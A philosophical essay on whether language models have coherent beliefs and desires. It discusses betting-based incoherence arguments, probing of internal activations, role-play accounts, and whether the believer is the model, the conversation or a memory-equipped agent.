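In 2023, he thought that GPT-4 might already believe* that Paris is the capital of France. When he suggested that the capital was Nice, the model contradicted him, and it recommended other cities for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. But he judged that it didn't believe* that the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table is cobalt (the correct answer), iron or technetium. He expected that models would become steadier, and that people would find it useful to talk about their beliefs* and would drop the asterisk. This is a prediction about how people will talk, and it leaves open whether belief in the full sense requires experience.

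The same conditions apply to the three answers about Red and Blue. A model that uses greedy selection gives each answer every time, so it meets the first condition for all three. But two of the answers, "Red or Blue will win" and "Red won't win", together imply that Blue will win, and the third answer contradicts this. The model therefore fails to draw a straightforward conclusion, and its beliefs* about the league are in-between at best. The historian's beliefs also conflict, but inferring that a particular claim in her book is false is hardly straightforward, because she would need the other 99 claims and the preface as premises.

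On this account, incoherence about football doesn't affect what the model believes* about Paris. Goldstein's derivations require the model to be uncertain, and where it is almost certain, its answers to related questions will nearly always agree. Desires could vary by topic in the same way. A model might have no settled preference among the poem, the chess game and the letter but reliably choose any of them over writing an insult. A critic would have to find incoherence on nearly every topic to show that a model has no beliefs or desires at all.

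### Coherence at the human rate

For dispositionalists, Goldstein suggests building a benchmark to measure how often models behave incoherently. If a model is coherent as often as people are, that might be enough for it to fit the stereotypes of belief and desire.

However, there is no single human rate to compare it with. The conjunction fallacy rates above range from 25 to 85 per cent, depending on the question. For circular choices, Regenwetter and colleagues give a count for each of their 18 participants. There are ten ways to pick three gambles from five, and each person made every choice 20 times, so each set of gambles allowed 200 possible circles per person. On average, about 11 per cent of these were circles when the prizes were money and about 3 per cent when they were goods such as coffees or film rentals, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would give.

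The participants also ranged from some who produced no circles in a set to one who produced 55 out of 200, or about 28 per cent. Goldstein's model with four rankings has the same rate if it samples, so on this measure it is as incoherent as the least consistent person in the study. The reward-trained model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1 has a rate of 13 per cent, close to the average for money.

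Counting circles can be misleading, though. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, although either exception reverses only one pair. In the experiment, only one participant made choices that didn't fit varying transitive rankings. The two sets of choices that didn't fit contained 29 and 46 circles, but twelve other sets contained more than 29 and did fit.

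A fair comparison would also need similar conditions for people and models. Regenwetter and colleagues put other gambles between the repeated choices to make participants less likely to remember their earlier answers, but a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answers. Both people and models should be able to say that they have no preference, because someone who is indifferent but has to choose will often make circular choices by chance. Researchers should also analyse each person separately, since pooled answers can't show how coherent any one person is.

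Even matching the overall human rate of mistakes might not be enough. People make mistakes about Linda but hardly ever about their own names or whether they are indoors. A model that made as many mistakes but spread them evenly across topics would match the human rate without fitting the stereotype for any particular belief. The benchmark would therefore have to compare people and models topic by topic. Goldstein also offers the human rate only as a sufficient condition, so a model that didn't meet this condition could still have beliefs.

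## Whether coherent beliefs could lie inside the network

Interpretationists and dispositionalists judge whether a model has beliefs by what it says and chooses. Representationalists look for beliefs among its inner states, so they can accept that its outputs are incoherent and still hold that its beliefs are coherent.

On Jerry Fodor's version of the view, beliefs are inner representations built from parts, much as sentences are. Suppose a football fan has one representation that means "if it rains, the match is off" and another that means "it is raining". These count as beliefs partly because together they tend to cause a third, "the match is off", which, if he wanted to watch, keeps him at home. The causes and effects of the representations mirror the steps of reasoning.

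Fodor's view still requires coherence because, as Goldstein points out, the representations have to interact in ways that mostly follow the rules of logic. But outputs are only indirect evidence of how the representations interact. For example, a radio announcer who reads "the match is on" from an old script may believe that the match is off.

Neural networks seem to have inner representations that affect what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it a board or the rules. The researchers could tell from the model's inner states alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited those states to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. The model did equally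 well on games that began with a first move the researchers had left out of its training.

But a model's inner states are not always more coherent than its outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can do well on standard tests while their inner models of a game or a map vary in coherence.

### A person trapped in a model

Goldstein imagines a person who has lost her body and is trapped inside a language model. She controls only the token probabilities, which the usual procedure then turns into text. Her friends outside try to infer her beliefs and desires from the bets the model accepts. They fail because the bets guarantee a loss. But she still has beliefs and desires, and she might find another way to reach her friends. She could arrange for the first letters of successive bets to spell "help", or refer them to a book that lists the bets she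 would really accept.

Goldstein uses the case to concede that a network with incoherent outputs could contain an agent with coherent beliefs. He says she can't avoid the losing bets, but this doesn't follow if she controls the token probabilities. To spell "help" under greedy selection, she has to make the right token the most probable one at each step. She could use the same method to make "21 dollars" the most probable price for the bet on Red, "25 dollars" for Blue and "46 dollars" for "Red or Blue". The casino couldn't exploit these prices, because the first two add up to the third. If the model samples, she needs to give each price a probability close to 1, but she also needs high probabilities to spell "help" reliably. With a probability of 0.4 for each letter, "help" would come out less than 3 per cent of the time.

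Goldstein could add that the agent must keep predicting human text accurately, which would force her to spread probability over the prices that people name. But then she doesn't control the prices, so the losing bets aren't her own actions, just as a statement read out at gunpoint isn't the hostage's own.

Whether a real network contains anything like the trapped person is an empirical question. Researchers have looked for a model's beliefs in its token probabilities and in the states of its earlier layers.

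### Credences from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues read a model's credence in a claim from the probabilities of its possible answers to a question of the form "Is it the case that Red will win the league?" They add up the probabilities of all the affirmative answers, such as "yes", "sure" and "yeah", and do the same for the negative ones. The credence is then

affirmative / (affirmative + negative)

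Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.20 and other affirmative answers total 0.04, while "no" has 0.32 and other negative answers total 0.04. The remaining 0.40 goes to evasive replies such as "As an AI language model, I can't predict that." The credence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.36) = 0.4. The probability of "yes" alone is only half that, because so much of the total goes to evasive replies. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives 0.20 / 0.52, or about 0.38, which may be close enough in practice.

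They leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that Red will win". A model should say it is sure only if its credence is high, and researchers can't check this if the phrase has already helped determine the credence.

In the first league example, this method gives credences of 0.4 for Red, 0.4 for Blue and 0.8 for "Red or Blue". These credences obey the axioms of probability, although the model's three answers under greedy selection contradict one another. Someone who attributes beliefs to the model could therefore say that its credences are coherent and that greedy selection merely rounds them to "yes" or "no".

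The definition does not guarantee coherence, however. A model might assent to "Red will win" and to "Red won't win" with a probability of 0.6 each, and Hofweber and colleagues would still assign it both credences. They think whether it is at fault depends on how it was trained. The people who wrote its training text contradict one another, so a pure text predictor may be doing its job well when it gives each claim a probability above half. Hofweber and colleagues contrast such a model with humans, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

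They think coherence norms apply to a model trained to be truthful, and for credences they rely on an argument by James Joyce. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a system has credence 0.6 that Red will win and 0.6 that Red won't. Its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not Red wins. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, which is more accurate. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the probability axioms, some others that obey them are more accurate whatever happens. So a system that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

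Training on people's ratings can give a model the aim of saying what is true, though Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe is true, and they can be wrong. They also note that a chatbot has been trained both to predict text and to earn good ratings, so when it contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or accurately reproducing the incoherence in its training text. To separate these explanations, Hase, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. But when the researchers edited what the model had learned, its other credences fell far short of what an ideal reasoner would have concluded.

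It is also unclear whether a credence measured this way guides anything besides yes-or-no answers. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in Red's winning should price the casino's bet at 40 dollars. If a model's prices follow Goldstein's casino example, it will give a price of 30 dollars, because its price comes from the token probabilities for a different question. The number 0.4 would then describe only how the model answers one type of question, whereas a person's credence also affects her bets and plans. Some models do better. Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred degree of belief predicted most of a capable model's answers to differently framed questions, as we would expect if something like a credence guided all of them.

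### Beliefs from activations

Token probabilities can't reveal a belief that a model conceals. If it has learned to lie about something, "yes" may have a high probability even though the network represents the true answer as "no". Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover such cases.

Other researchers therefore study a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Their main tool is a probe, a small, separate classifier. They record the network's activations on sentences they know to be true or false, train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences. This is like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes a sentence she has just read.

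A successful probe detects something that correlates with truth in the sentences tested, which may not be what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an inner state is like a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. On topics where we expect the model to have true beliefs, the internal state should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a system trained on much of the internet.

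However, a probe's accuracy on one set of sentences can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained accurate probes on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

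Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that it found two directions in the activations that track truth. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other is sensitive to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, each sentence gets a score of +1 or −1 on each direction:

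| Sentence | True? | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The two scores always agree on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those sentences cannot separate one score from the other. If it adds them up, it classifies every affirmative sentence correctly but does no better than chance on negated ones. A probe that used only the second direction would get every negated sentence wrong. In this example, the network does represent truth in a way that handles negation, and the errors come from the probe.

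The second standard is coherence. A probe should give the same result when a sentence is reworded, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations of sentences, and its results should be roughly consistent. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities the probe assigns to the two should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough on its own, because a probe could also pass this test by tracking what is true in a carefully written novel.

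Uniformity, the third standard, requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, we couldn't use a probe trained on known facts to learn what the model believes where we don't know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases in which the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe this standard as pragmatic, since better tools might reveal a pattern that current ones miss.

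More recent findings are more favourable. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent truth along a clear direction that carries over from one set of sentences to another, and work by Bao and colleagues (2025) also suggests that researchers can overcome many of the problems with negation. Friedman and Duede still find no consensus on whether these models have beliefs. Most of this research concerns settled facts, whereas Goldstein's argument depends on cases where the model is uncertain. A network might consistently represent Paris as the capital of France but have no consistent representation of Red's chances of winning the league.

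### Whether inner states guide action

Goldstein thinks inner states fail the last of the four standards, use. This standard requires the model to rely on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output. Researchers test this by changing the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, then shifted its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side. If the model's answers get systematically worse after such a change, that is evidence that it was using the state.

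Goldstein's first objection is that even a state with such effects doesn't produce outputs the way a belief does. A person's beliefs lead to action only together with her desires, and the two determine how attractive each option is. He argues that a language model's outputs depend on how probable they are, without any desire playing a role. He describes an alternative design in which the network also produces a utility function and selects text by expected value, but current models aren't built this way. Token probabilities can't serve as expected values either, because the two combine differently.

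Training by reward weakens this objection. Goldstein is right that a token probability isn't an expected value, but it can depend on one. In the ideal case described earlier, the logarithm of the odds depends on the difference in reward, so something with the structure of value can determine a probability. The model in that example had utilities of 2 for the poem, 1 for chess and 0 for the letter. Suppose we offer it a coin toss between the poem and chess. If the reward for choosing the toss is its expected utility, 1.5, the model will choose it over the letter with a probability of 0.82. That is between its probabilities of choosing chess (0.73) and the poem (0.88) over the letter, as we would expect if it valued the toss at the average of the two tasks.

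Training a network with rewards doesn't establish that it has desires, because it might just have learned habits that earned rewards during training. Evolution favoured animals that left many offspring, but few animals think about offspring when they eat. To attribute desires to the network, a representationalist needs evidence of an inner state that represents how good an outcome would be and combines with beliefs to produce a choice.

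Changing the model's activations could supply part of that evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who wants to save money and can buy a record player for 50 dollars or a similar one for 75. It recommends the first. If researchers pushed its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, it should recommend the second instead "because it is cheaper". They could then repeat the test with a buyer who wants to spend as much as possible, and the same edit should move the recommendation from the second to the first. A representation that passed both tests would be combining with a goal to shape the recommendation, as beliefs do. The goal comes from the prompt, so the tests would not settle whether the model has any goals of its own.

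Researchers have found some inner states that resemble goals. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on models that write rhyming couplets. Partway through a line, such a model can have an inner state that represents a word at least ten tokens ahead and influences the words in between. Williams doubts that this state is an intention of the human kind, partly because an alternative such as "cat" may also influence a model that has selected "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in mind and arrange their actions so that they can switch to it. The state is still far from a settled preference for poems over chess, but it does help to produce an output by representing a result.

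### When the actions are still incoherent

Goldstein accepts that his first objection isn't decisive, since a network could in principle develop credences and utilities in its deeper layers and use them to set its token probabilities. His second objection is meant to apply even if this happens. The model would still answer the casino prompt incoherently, and many theories hold that beliefs must cause at least fairly coherent actions.

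This objection is hard to reconcile with his own story. The trapped person's outputs are as incoherent as any model's, yet he says she is still an agent on the inside. He could reply that her beliefs would lead to coherent action if she got her body back, whereas a network has never had another way to act. But if having beliefs and desires depends on how internal states would guide action in better conditions, incoherent outputs in present conditions are not enough to show that a network lacks them.

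The objection also assumes that incoherent outputs are unavoidable, but the proof doesn't show this for models trained with reinforcement learning. If a network's internal credences and utilities controlled its token probabilities, it might put nearly all the probability on one coherent set of prices.

For a representationalist, it matters whether the incoherence begins in the model's inner states or only in its choice of words. Researchers could ask a model the three questions about Red, Blue and "Red or Blue" in separate conversations and read its credence from the activations each time. If the credences were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 while the answers contradicted one another, the incoherence would arise only in the choice of words. If the credences changed with the wording of the questions or failed to add up, the inner states would be incoherent too, and representationalism would not avoid the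 problem. The activations last only while the network processes a text, so a stable belief would also have to reappear in much the same form whenever the topic came up. We can't infer the outcome of this experiment from probe results for well-known facts.

### Representations without consistency

Some representationalists think even incoherent inner states could be beliefs. In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum agree with Fodor that to believe something is to stand in the right relation to a structured inner representation. But they leave it to psychology to discover what that relation is. It depends on how people actually acquire, store and change beliefs, which they don't always do rationally.

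Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so two beliefs can contradict each other without interacting. People also tend to adjust their beliefs to protect a good opinion of themselves when the evidence threatens it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat such facts as part of what psychology has learned about belief, though these facts would count as malfunctions if beliefs had to follow the rules of logic.

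If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, the second step of the three-step argument fails for representationalists, because logical coherence isn't what makes a state a belief. Incoherence alone would then not decide whether a language model has beliefs. We would also need to know whether the network's states follow the generalizations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on. These come from human psychology, and a network's states might not follow them. A model has no obvious self-esteem to protect, for instance. We would have to decide which of these generalizations matter for belief in general and which only describe human beings.

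### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede argue that evidence from inside a network isn't enough to attribute beliefs without behavioural evidence. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, although she wouldn't rely on it outside her work. Accepted claims guide what she does, fit together fairly well and can concern any subject. Acceptance could therefore meet much the same standards as belief, and researchers using a probe might not be able to tell the two apart.

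A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what someone accepts can change with the stakes. To find out which state a model is in, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to replace such tests, and point out that even designing suitable data for a probe would itself be a research project.

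Another worry is that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, a probe for whether a disc is black or white gives very different results from a probe for whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what most experts believe, since truth and expert opinion agree on almost every sentence that researchers can label with confidence.

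Friedman and Duede compare this with a lesson from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but didn't realize that prey produce much more localized signals until they watched the fish hunt. This led them to discover a mechanism in the brain that filters such signals, which they wouldn't have known to look for without observing the behaviour.

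This demand is weaker than Goldstein's. Friedman and Duede ask for evidence of how a model behaves across situations, but they don't say that it must behave coherently to have beliefs. Their distinction also suggests another explanation of contradictory outputs. A model that accepts one claim about Red in the casino and another in a conversation between fans might be adapting to two purposes, as the barrister does. Its answers would then be compatible with a stable belief about Red, but they wouldn't show that the model has one. To show that, researchers would have to find something in the network that plays the same role as the barrister's opinion, which stays the same in court and at home.

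## Whether the believer is the conversation and not the model

Looking for a stable belief inside the network makes sense only if the network is the believer. Goldstein's derivations rest on the same assumption, since they treat answers from separate conversations as one agent's. If each conversation has its own agent, none of these agents has contradicted itself.

Goldstein counts this among the most promising replies to his argument. He distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs and desires in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which would exist only within a single conversation. His results count against the agent of the model, but the agent of the context might still be coherent.

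### How earlier answers limit later ones

Suppose a user asks all three football questions in one conversation. The model first puts Red at 30 per cent. Only one of its three hypotheses, P1, contains that figure, so if the model keeps to one outlook, it will put Blue at 40 per cent. When the user then asks about "Red or Blue", the context already contains both numbers. A model that is certain of the axioms of probability will give "70%" a token probability of 1, compared with 0.4 in a fresh conversation. In the casino, it would buy the first two bets for a total of 70 dollars and sell the third for 70, so it would break even.

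Goldstein claims only that nothing in principle prevents this, and he has a very powerful model in mind. How reliably real models do it has to be measured. But *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a general reason to expect it. Although writers disagree with one another, a single document is mostly consistent. A model trained on such documents starts with no commitment to any one set of beliefs, but the text in the context narrows down what its author could believe. So the training that makes a model's answers conflict between conversations should also make them consistent within one.

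The resulting outlook depends on the order of the questions. If the user starts with "Red or Blue", greedy selection outputs "30%", which rules out P1, and the model then has to put Red at 10 or 20 per cent. The agents of two conversations can therefore disagree about whether one of the two teams is likely to win, even though the conversations differ only in which question came first.

The same happens with the three tasks. If the model is first asked to choose between the poem and chess, it picks the poem. Chess beats the letter by two to one among the remaining rankings, and once the model picks chess, only poem–chess–letter is left. If it is first asked to choose between the letter and the poem, it picks the letter and then chess over the poem, so the poem comes last, and the preferences form no circle in either conversation.

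Yes-or-no answers are more awkward. The model gives Red and Blue a probability of 0.4 each, so when the user asks about Red first, it answers that Red won't win. If it then treats this answer as a fact, Blue's probability rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and it answers that Blue will win. Its answers are consistent, but it predicts a win for whichever team the user asks about second. If it instead treats its first answer as a guess and leaves the other probabilities alone, it contradicts itself as before. It can avoid both results by saying, as a sensible person would, that each team probably won't win but that one of the two probably will.

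### Characters and the game of twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a related account of conversation. They concentrate on networks trained only to predict text. To turn such a network into a chatbot, a developer starts the context with a hidden introduction that describes a character and gives some sample dialogue. The network then continues the text as that character might. Many characters fit a short introduction, and each new exchange rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the chatbot to an actor who improvises a part instead of learning it in advance.

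Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just makes each answer consistent with the ones it has already given. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. They conclude that it never chose an object at the start.

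*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes an online version of the game for teaching and compares it with the physicist John Wheeler's version. In Wheeler's, the players secretly agree not to choose an object, and each may answer freely as long as some object fits all the answers. The guesser eventually arrives at an object that nobody had in mind.

Consistent answers therefore don't show that there was a hidden choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) tests models with a game in which they must pick a secret word from a list and lose as soon as their answers contradict one another. A model could win every time without ever picking a word, as long as its answers stayed consistent.

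A single changed reply is weaker evidence than it seems that no object had been settled. The network computes the same activations whenever it reads the same text, so an object could be settled in those activations without appearing in the conversation, and sampling might still occasionally produce another name. Ruling this out would require generating the reply many times. If 99 replies out of 100 named a lighthouse, the lighthouse had in effect been settled on, whereas an even spread over ten objects would support Shanahan and colleagues. They also point out that a program could let the model write its choice in hidden notes, which would fix the object in the ordinary way.

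If "30%" is like the object in this game, the answer does not report an opinion the model had before the user asked. The agent of the context may still hold that opinion from then on.

Shanahan and colleagues, whom Goldstein cites for something like the idea of a context agent, don't think the characters literally believe anything. They think a character only appears to have beliefs, to the extent that the network plays it convincingly. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. Users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a fictional character. Sherlock Holmes has a fairly coherent set of opinions, but nobody concludes that a real detective holds them. Coherence within a conversation could likewise come from a well-drawn character rather than a real believer.

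But Sherlock Holmes can't answer a new question or send an email, and some chatbots can. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when a chatbot can affect the world through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant, and for an interpretationist there may be no difference.

### What exactly would the believer be?

A transcript doesn't believe anything, so the idea that the conversation is the believer needs a more exact statement. Chalmers provides one by asking what a user is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out four candidates from Chalmers's paper:

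| Candidate | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The trained model | It is a set of numbers, which compute nothing until a machine runs them |
| A particular machine running the model | It serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another |
| A virtual copy of the model, which several machines run in turn | The company can switch to another model in mid-conversation without seeming to replace the user's partner |
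| The thread of the conversation | Chalmers accepts this candidate |

A thread is a series of computing steps, possibly on different machines, each of which passes the conversation so far to the next. The text serves roughly the same role as a person's memory. Chalmers compares the question with the television series *Severance*, in which an employee has one stream of memories at work and another at home. The employee is one person if identity depends on the body, but two if it depends on memory. Chalmers leans towards the memory view, for both people and language models.

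Jonathan Birch rejects this kind of view. Keeling and Street (2026) report in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that he argues the processing is too scattered, since several models may contribute to one character in one conversation. He concludes that the character exists only as a projection in the user's mind. Keeling and Street defend the opposing view that characters could plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* supports Chalmers with the example of an online shopping cart. Machines around the world keep track of its contents, but the cart is still a real thing the customer can rely on.

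The shopping cart shows that a scattered thing can be real, but a believer also has to hold on to its opinions. Congdon doubts that a thread does. If a user tells the chatbot to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, although the thread continues. Congdon concludes that such states are predictions fitted to their context and that it isn't very useful to call them beliefs. He offers the reversal as an observation and has not measured how often it happens. But a novelist can write a villain's lines without changing her mind about murder, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the thread has lost its opinions. What the chatbot says after the scene is more revealing. If it returns to its earlier opinions without a reminder, the thread has kept something that the role did not replace.

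Trained chatbots also have some attitudes that recur in every conversation. Congdon mentions the concern for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models, though he thinks such lasting preferences are rare. Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices gives firmer evidence, because one attitude to risk accounted for most of a model's choices across separate prompts. Separate conversations share no memory, so this consistency has to come from the trained network, or from a character that training has made the network play by default.

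The believer may be the model for some beliefs and the conversation for others. If a chatbot tells every user that Paris is the capital of France, it would be odd to count a million short-lived believers who happen to agree. But if it gives Red a probability of 30 per cent in one conversation and 10 per cent in the next, and builds on the figure each time, only the agent of the context could have a definite opinion about Red.

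### Coherence or deference

A model's later answers might fit its earlier ones just because it continues whatever text it is given. On Goldstein's account, if a prompt puts Red at 30 per cent and Blue at 40, the only figure that fits for the pair is 70, no matter who wrote the numbers. If a developer edited the context so that the chatbot seemed to have answered 10 and 20, it should say 30 just as readily, since this only requires adding the two numbers.

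A person may also defer to a record of what she said, but not to just any record. If she were shown a note in her own handwriting that gave her local team a 95 per cent chance of winning the league, she might say that she must have been joking. The agent of the context would look more like a believer if the model sometimes rejected a planted answer in this way, and if it changed related figures together when given new information. For example, if told that Red's best striker had broken his leg, the model should lower its figure for Red, perhaps raise the one for Blue, and adjust the one for "Red or Blue" to match, whereas a model that merely deferred to the record would still give 30.

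Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser, someone who sticks to a choice even if she later prefers something else. Suppose she has circular preferences among the three tasks and has already chosen the poem over chess and chess over the letter. She would have preferred the letter to the poem if the question had come up on its own, but she now refuses to pay to swap the poem for the letter, so nobody can run a money pump on her.

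Goldstein leaves open how to describe a model that behaves like this. Its first choices may have given it coherent desires, or it may still have circular desires, with the earlier choices stopping the last of them from taking effect. Both descriptions predict that it will refuse the third trade, so to tell them apart we have to look at choices that the earlier ones don't settle. Suppose the user now offers a fourth task, painting a picture, and the model picks it over the poem. If the model now ranks the poem above chess and chess above the letter, it should also pick the picture over the letter, pay more to keep the poem than to keep chess, and advise a similar agent to start with the poem. If it is only sticking to what it said, its answers should be much the same as in a fresh conversation.

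A resolute person also usually has a reason to hold firm, such as seeing that she would otherwise pay for nothing, whereas a text predictor may hold firm only because speakers in its training text rarely reverse themselves within a page.

Goldstein also asks whether a person who bets incoherently unless she remembers her earlier bets would have rational beliefs and desires. Such a person might have amnesia and write every price in a notebook. With the notebook open, she prices the three bets at 30, 40 and 70 dollars. Without it, she prices the last one, "Red or Blue", at 30. It seems wrong to say that she had a definite credence in "Red or Blue" all along. But she obviously has many other beliefs, because the notebook would be useless to her if she didn't know what a bet is, that only one team can win, and that 30 and 40 make 70.

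If the believer is the conversation and not the model, it can be coherent only if the model brings the axioms of probability and the meanings of words to every conversation, since these can't come from the conversation's earlier answers. If they amount to beliefs, then the model has some stable beliefs. If they don't, it is harder to see why the figures derived from them should count as beliefs.

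Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggested in 1998 that a notebook can hold beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in his notebook. They argued that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. On that view, the context could hold the agent's beliefs. But Otto carries his notebook everywhere and has accepted what is in it, while a context is normally no longer used once the conversation ends.

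### Believers that last for one conversation

A believer that lasts only as long as a conversation can still have beliefs, as far as its short life is concerned. Someone who notices that it is raining and dies a minute later did believe that it was raining. It is stranger that such a believer's opinions may depend on chance. If the model samples its outputs, it starts with "30%" or "10%" for Red at random, and everything it later says about the league builds on that number.

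People may sometimes do something similar. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 students whether they would buy each of several products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest offered $16. But nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so their prices made sense relative to one another even though the starting point was arbitrary. Later experiments by other researchers found much weaker effects. Even if the original result is right, nobody would say that the students did not want the keyboard.

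An arbitrary origin makes an opinion unreasonable, but whether it is an opinion at all depends on what the system does with it afterwards. In Frankish's example, ChatGPT went on to use its answer about where Balzac married. If each conversation has its own agent, one agent believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv and another believed that he married in Paris, so no agent held both beliefs.

Treating each conversation as a separate believer easily removes the contradiction between them, but critics can object that the same move would make anyone coherent. If a man accepts an invitation on Monday and denies on Tuesday that he ever wanted to go, we don't treat him as two people who disagree, because he remembers on Tuesday what he said on Monday and has to answer for it. If a chatbot has no access to its other conversations, we have an independent reason to treat each one as a separate believer.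 That reason no longer applies once a program carries notes from one conversation to the next.

### Systems that keep their beliefs in writing

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini base their case for artificial beliefs and desires on programs of this sort. Their main example, the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party, is Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file called a memory stream, to which the program adds a sentence whenever the resident observes something. Because the file soon becomes long, the language model rates each entry's importance and its relevance to the present situation. It also draws general conclusions from the entries, such as what the resident values, and writes a plan for the day. The program adds these to the file and can revise the plan if something unexpected happens.

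Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". The sentence counts as a belief because the program feeds it to the model when the agent plans and acts, so that it combines with the agent's goals to produce behaviour. If someone changed the date of the Valentine's Day party in the memory stream, the agent should invite people for the new date. Researchers can check this without having to find the belief among a network's activations.

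Goldstein can therefore doubt that language models have beliefs while defending the view that language agents do. An agent can save an answer to a file and use it in a later conversation that would otherwise have no record of it. If the file gives Red a 30 per cent chance and Blue 40 per cent, the agent can give a 70 per cent chance of either Red or Blue a week later.

Storage doesn't guarantee coherence, however. The file could contain all three of the inconsistent answers about the league. Retrieval can also fail: if the model rates the entry about Blue as unimportant, the program may leave it out, and the agent will answer as if it had never considered the question. People have much the same problem, as Cherniak pointed out. But a correction the agent writes into its file can last, unlike the temporary repair in a chat.

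An opponent can say that the file only tells the network which character to play, so a resident who "wants" to give a party is just a role in a longer play. This objection is weaker here than against a chatbot, because what the resident did yesterday affects what it does today. The objection also leaves no grounds for calling the network the believer, since the resident would still be planning the party if a developer replaced the network with a newer one and kept the file.

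### Telling the candidates apart

The simplest evidence would come from comparing how often a model's answers agree within one conversation and across different conversations. With Goldstein's weights for the three tasks, a model that samples will give the same answer to "poem or chess?" in two fresh conversations only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it repeats its answer almost every time within one conversation, that stability comes from the conversation rather than the model. For the capital of France, both rates should be close to 100 per cent, so there is no need to treat each conversation as a separate believer. Researchers would have to make the comparison separately for each topic and each role that a user can assign, since roles can change a model's choices.

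High agreement within a conversation could still reflect deference rather than belief. Tests that use planted answers, new evidence and unfamiliar options, as in the examples of the striker and the picture, would help to tell the two apart.

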